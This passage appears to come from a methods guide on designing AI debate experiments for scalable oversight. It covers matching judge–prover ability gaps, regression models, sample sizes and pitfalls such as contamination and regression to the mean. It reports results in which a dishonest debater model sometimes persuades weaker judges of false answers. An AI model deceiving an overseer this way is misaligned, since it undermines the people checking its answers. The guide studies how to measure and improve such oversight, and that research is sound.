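3. Check for differential item functioning (DIF) between model families, and for more than one ability within a domain. If algebra and geometry turn out to be separate abilities, the experimenter can treat them as two domains or fix the mix in advance. Krumdick and colleagues adapt item selection to this case by choosing items that reduce the uncertainty about several abilities together.

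4. Put both domains on a common unit by linking, then choose pairs of models and items that match. Suppose the judge has an ability of 0.4 in reading and −0.6 in mathematics. A prover at 1.7 in reading and another at 0.7 in mathematics both lead it by 1.3. Reading items of difficulty 0 and mathematics items of difficulty −1 then put the judge 0.4 above the items in both domains. The spread of difficulty should match too, because an average distance of 0.4 could also come from a mixture of trivial and impossible items.

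5. Run the protocol and a baseline on these items, which should not be the ones that measured the models' abilities. Elasky and colleagues kept the prover's initial answer the same in every condition, so that a change in the verdict could come only from the rest of the transcript. It is worth repeating the match at several gaps, such as 0.5, 1.3 and 2.5 logits, because a single gap can't show how the benefit changes with the gap.

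6. Fit a statistical model of the verdicts in which the gap and the domain have separate terms.

### The outcome regression

Each verdict is either right or wrong, so a logistic regression is a natural choice:

log-odds(right) = β₀ + β₁J + β₂G + β₃D + T × (τ₀ + τ₁J + τ₂G + τ₃D) + u

J is the judge's distance from the item and G is the gap, both on the judging scale. D is 0 for reading and 1 for mathematics. T is 1 when the judge has heard the debate and 0 in the baseline. The equation has no term for the prover's distance because it equals J + G, so the software couldn't estimate its effect separately from those of J and G. The term u stands for random differences between judges, provers and items, and for differences between pairs in how much they benefit from debate.

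The τ coefficients describe the benefit of debate. τ₂ is the change in that benefit with each extra logit of gap when the judge's distance stays the same. τ₃ is the difference in benefit between mathematics and reading at the same gap and the same distance, which a comparison of two unmatched experiments cannot provide. If debate helps most at moderate gaps, as Kenton and colleagues suspected, the regression also needs a term in G². A term in G × D would allow the gap to matter more in one domain than in the other.

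Suppose the judge alone is right 60% of the time in both domains, and debate raises this to 75% in reading and 68% in mathematics. In log-odds, debate adds 0.69 in reading and 0.35 in mathematics, so τ₃ is about −0.34. Suppose also that τ₂ is −0.5, so each extra logit of gap reduces the benefit by half a logit. If the true gap in mathematics were nearly 0.7 logits wider than measured, that error would explain the whole difference between the domains. The experimenter therefore has to know whether an error this large is plausible.

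Such regressions, called generalized linear mixed models, are common in other sciences, but Keller and colleagues note that AI evaluators rarely use them. The random terms are important because verdicts from the same judge, or on the same item, are not independent. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared several methods and found that those that ignored this grouping could produce spurious differences between models. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides software for Bayesian versions, which are useful when there are few data. A Bayesian model can also estimate the abilities and the regression together, so that the result reflects the uncertainty in the gap. Treating a noisy gap as exact tends to pull τ₂ towards zero.

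### How many items a gap needs

In the medium row of the first table, the judge scores 60% and the prover 85%. Their log-odds are 0.41 and 1.73, which gives the gap of 1.33. Suppose both answered 200 items of known difficulty. Each item contributes P(1 − P) of information, so the standard errors are:

SE(judge) = 1 / √(200 × 0.60 × 0.40) = 0.14

SE(prover) = 1 / √(200 × 0.85 × 0.15) = 0.20

SE(gap) = √(0.14² + 0.20²) = 0.245

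The 95% interval for the gap is ±1.96 times the last figure, or about ±0.48. Comparing two domains with equally precise gaps multiplies the error by √2, so the measured gaps must differ by about 0.68 before the difference is statistically significant. In the regression example, a mismatch of nearly 0.7 would have explained the entire effect of the domain, and 200 items are barely enough to rule out a mismatch that large.

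More items help slowly, because halving the error takes four times as many. Choosing items for information helps too:

| Items answered by each model in each domain | 95% interval for one gap | Smallest significant difference between two gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 200 at the original difficulty | ±0.48 | 0.68 |
| 200 halfway between judge and prover | ±0.41 | 0.59 |
| 200 at each model's own level | ±0.39 | 0.55 |
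| 800 at the original difficulty | ±0.24 | 0.34 |
| 800 at each model's own level | ±0.20 | 0.28 |

Choosing items matched to each model's level helps only modestly here because the original items already suit the judge and are only somewhat easy for the prover. It helps much more when the gap is wide. If the prover scored 98% instead of 85%, 200 original items would give an interval of ±1.03, while matched items would still give ±0.39.

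A true difference of 0.68 would reach significance only about half the time. With 200 items, the true difference would have to be about 0.97 to give an 80% chance of detection. Failing to find a difference is therefore weak evidence that two gaps match. To claim a match to within 0.3 logits, an experimenter needs the whole 95% interval for the difference to lie between −0.3 and 0.3. Even if the two estimates were identical, this would take about 1,000 of the original items in each domain, or 700 well-chosen ones.

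These figures assume that nobody can guess the answers. On two-option questions, the same scores imply a gap of 2.23 logits after the correction for guessing, and the interval doubles to ±0.97. Open-answer questions are therefore much better for measuring solving. Judging is usually a choice between "right" and "wrong", so measuring it with the same precision takes more items.

Related items widen the interval further. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared ordinary standard errors with ones that allow for several questions about the same passage. The corrected error was three times as large on the reading test DROP, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, a reading test with far fewer questions per passage. An experimenter who compares reading with mathematics should therefore take one or two questions from each of many texts.

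### What goes wrong in practice

#### Few judges

The regression estimates the gap's effect mainly from differences between pairs of models, so thousands of verdicts from five pairs provide little more information about that effect than five observations would. Suppose the benefit of debate varies between pairs with a standard deviation of half a logit, for reasons unrelated to the gap. With five separate pairs in each domain, the 95% interval for the difference between domains could not be narrower than about ±0.62 logits, however many items the judges saw. With 20 pairs in each domain, it could shrink to about ±0.31. Using the same judges in both domains can narrow the interval further if their peculiarities carry over from one domain to the other.

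Some available models also can't serve as judges. Elasky and colleagues tried to replace the judge in their smallest pair with Qwen3.5-4B, but it got stuck repeating itself so often that they left out its results. Excluding a judge that malfunctions is reasonable, but experimenters should set the rule for doing so before anyone sees whether debate helped.

#### Contaminated items

If some items were in the prover's training data, the prover may remember the answers. Suppose it remembers a fifth of the 200 items and gets 85% of the rest right. Its score rises from 85% to 88%, which widens the measured gap by 0.26 logits. If this happened only in mathematics, two pairs that looked matched would have different true gaps. New items avoid the problem but have no calibration data, and sending them to many companies' models for calibration may expose them. One compromise is to calibrate new items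 on open models that run locally, then keep the items private until the experiment is over.

#### Human judges

A person may be able to answer only a few dozen items. If a human judge scores 60% on 40 items while the prover answers 200, the interval for the gap between them is ±0.74 logits, even if neither can get items right by guessing. Experimenters can estimate a group's average ability more precisely than the ability of any one member. If people's abilities have a standard deviation of one logit, testing 50 people on 20 items each gives the population's average ability to within about ±0.30 logits. Collecting the same 1,000 answers from only five people would give ±0.89, because five people may not be typical of the population.

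Matching on a group's average is looser, since some members will be much closer to the prover than others, but it may be the only option when each person judges once. Carro and colleagues had each person judge only once so that one debate couldn't influence the verdict on another. Before recruiting, they calculated that they needed at least 200 participants to detect a medium-sized interaction between the protocol and people's prior beliefs across ten groups. Detecting an interaction half that size would take roughly four times as many people. Studies of whether debate helps more at one gap than at another also test for an interaction, so they are likely to need large samples too.

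#### Repeated sampling

Language models can answer the same item many times, which reduces the noise in their answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls this prediction noise, and distinguishes it from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Repetition can't reduce data noise. In an example of Miller's, where a model's chances of success are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, K answers to each question multiply the variance of the average score by:

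(1 + 2/K) / 3

Two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but the reduction can never exceed two thirds. Ten answers to each of 200 questions therefore give about the same precision as one answer to each of 500 questions. Treating them as 2,000 independent answers would make the interval far too narrow. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behavior.

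Repeating questions helps more on some tasks than on others. NIST describes two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The models answered each question more consistently when it was about a simple table than when it was about whether an argument was valid. Repeating questions would therefore help more with the arguments, and adding new questions would help more with the tables.

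#### Regression to the mean

Choosing pairs by their measured gaps also selects for errors in the measurements. Suppose the true gaps among the candidate pairs average 0.5 logits in reading and 1.5 in mathematics, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both. The experimenter picks a pair from each domain with a measured gap of 1.33. This gap is unusually wide for reading, so the measurement there is probably too high, and slightly narrow for mathematics, where the measurement is probably a little low. With 200 items, the expected true gap is 1.17 in reading and 1.36 in mathematics. With 50 items, the expected gaps are 0.92 and 1.41, which differ by about half a logit.

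Using more pairs doesn't remove this bias, because it has the same direction in every pair. The experimenter can select pairs with one set of items, measure their gaps again with another, and use the second measurements in the regression. The experimenter can also shrink each estimate towards its own domain's average, much as the priors that Truong and Koyejo describe shrink ability estimates. Shrinking estimates from both domains towards one common average would be a mistake, because the domains' averages differ.

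Selecting items that a judge got wrong causes a similar problem. Suppose a judge has a 60% chance of answering each item correctly, and the experimenter keeps only the items it got wrong. On a second attempt without help, the judge will get about 60% of them right. Comparing the debate with the first attempt would therefore show a gain of about 60 points even if debate didn't help, so the judge has to answer the selected items alone again to provide a baseline.

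### Cheaper designs

#### One prover and a ladder of judges

The full procedure needs many models and a large item bank. A smaller experiment uses one prover and several judges of increasing ability. The debates take place once and every judge reads the same transcripts, so adding a judge takes little extra work. The experimenter can also compare judges item by item, which reduces the noise. By Miller's formula, a correlation of 0.5 between two equally noisy sets of scores halves the variance of the difference between them.

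If the items vary in difficulty, a ladder can separate the judge's distance from the items from its gap with the prover, since the same judge will be close to some items and far from others. But with only one prover, every increase in the judge's ability narrows the gap by the same amount. The experimenter can't tell whether a weak judge fails because this prover is too far ahead or because the judge can't follow a long argument by anyone. Adding a second prover, even on a fraction of the items, lets the experimenter test this. Engels and colleagues went further and had every overseer play every opponent.

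#### Graded knowledge

Experimenters can also vary what the judge knows while keeping the models the same. A small experiment published online in 2026 did this with questions about three invented worlds, which no model could have met in training. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B debated with a full description of the world in front of them. The judge had no description, but could put a limited number of yes-or-no questions about it to another model. The judge was either a third copy of the 70B model, so that it lacked only knowledge, or a much smaller 8B model. The table shows how often the dishonest debater won, based on 318 debates per cell:

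| Questions allowed | 70B judge | 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

The design varies knowledge and ability separately, but the number of questions a judge could ask was a poor measure of knowledge, since both judges did worse when they could ask a few. Sometimes the answering model rejected a true statement because the description did not mention one of its details. At other times the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant claim and then trusted the debater who had made it. An experimenter who varies knowledge in steps should first check that each increase raises the judge's accuracy when there is no debate, and can then express the increases in logits.

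The choice of scale also affects whether knowledge and ability appear to interact. Replacing the 70B judge with the 8B judge added 16.7 percentage points of error both with no questions and with two, so knowledge and ability appear to have independent effects. In logits, the increase in error falls from about 2.5 to 1.2, which suggests that knowledge and ability interact. The 2.5 is imprecise because it depends on the 70B judge's 1.9% error rate, which represents only about six debates.

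Graded knowledge is still a useful way to vary the conditions for a fixed pair of models, though it can't replace a gap in ability.

#### Accuracy before the debate

The easiest option is to ask the judge for an answer before the debate, as Carro and colleagues did, and include that answer in the regression. This requires no calibrated items. It shows whether the debate corrected wrong answers or reversed right ones, and when a judge has little room to improve.

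A judge's accuracy before a debate can change while its ability stays the same. Carro and colleagues prompted Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false general belief about each topic. Before the debates, its accuracy was 91% with the true beliefs and 13% with the false ones. If a regression used these figures as measures of ability, one model would count as two judges of very different ability. After the debates, accuracy was 93% with the true beliefs and 8% with the false ones, so debate did not help the judge that had far more room to improve.

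The judge's first answers also contain no information about the prover, so to estimate the gap, the experimenter has to give the prover the same questions without assigning it a side, and adjust for the questions' difficulty. Carro and colleagues also tried using people's confidence before the debate as a rough proxy for the gap. Less confident people gained about four percentage points more from debate than confident ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.
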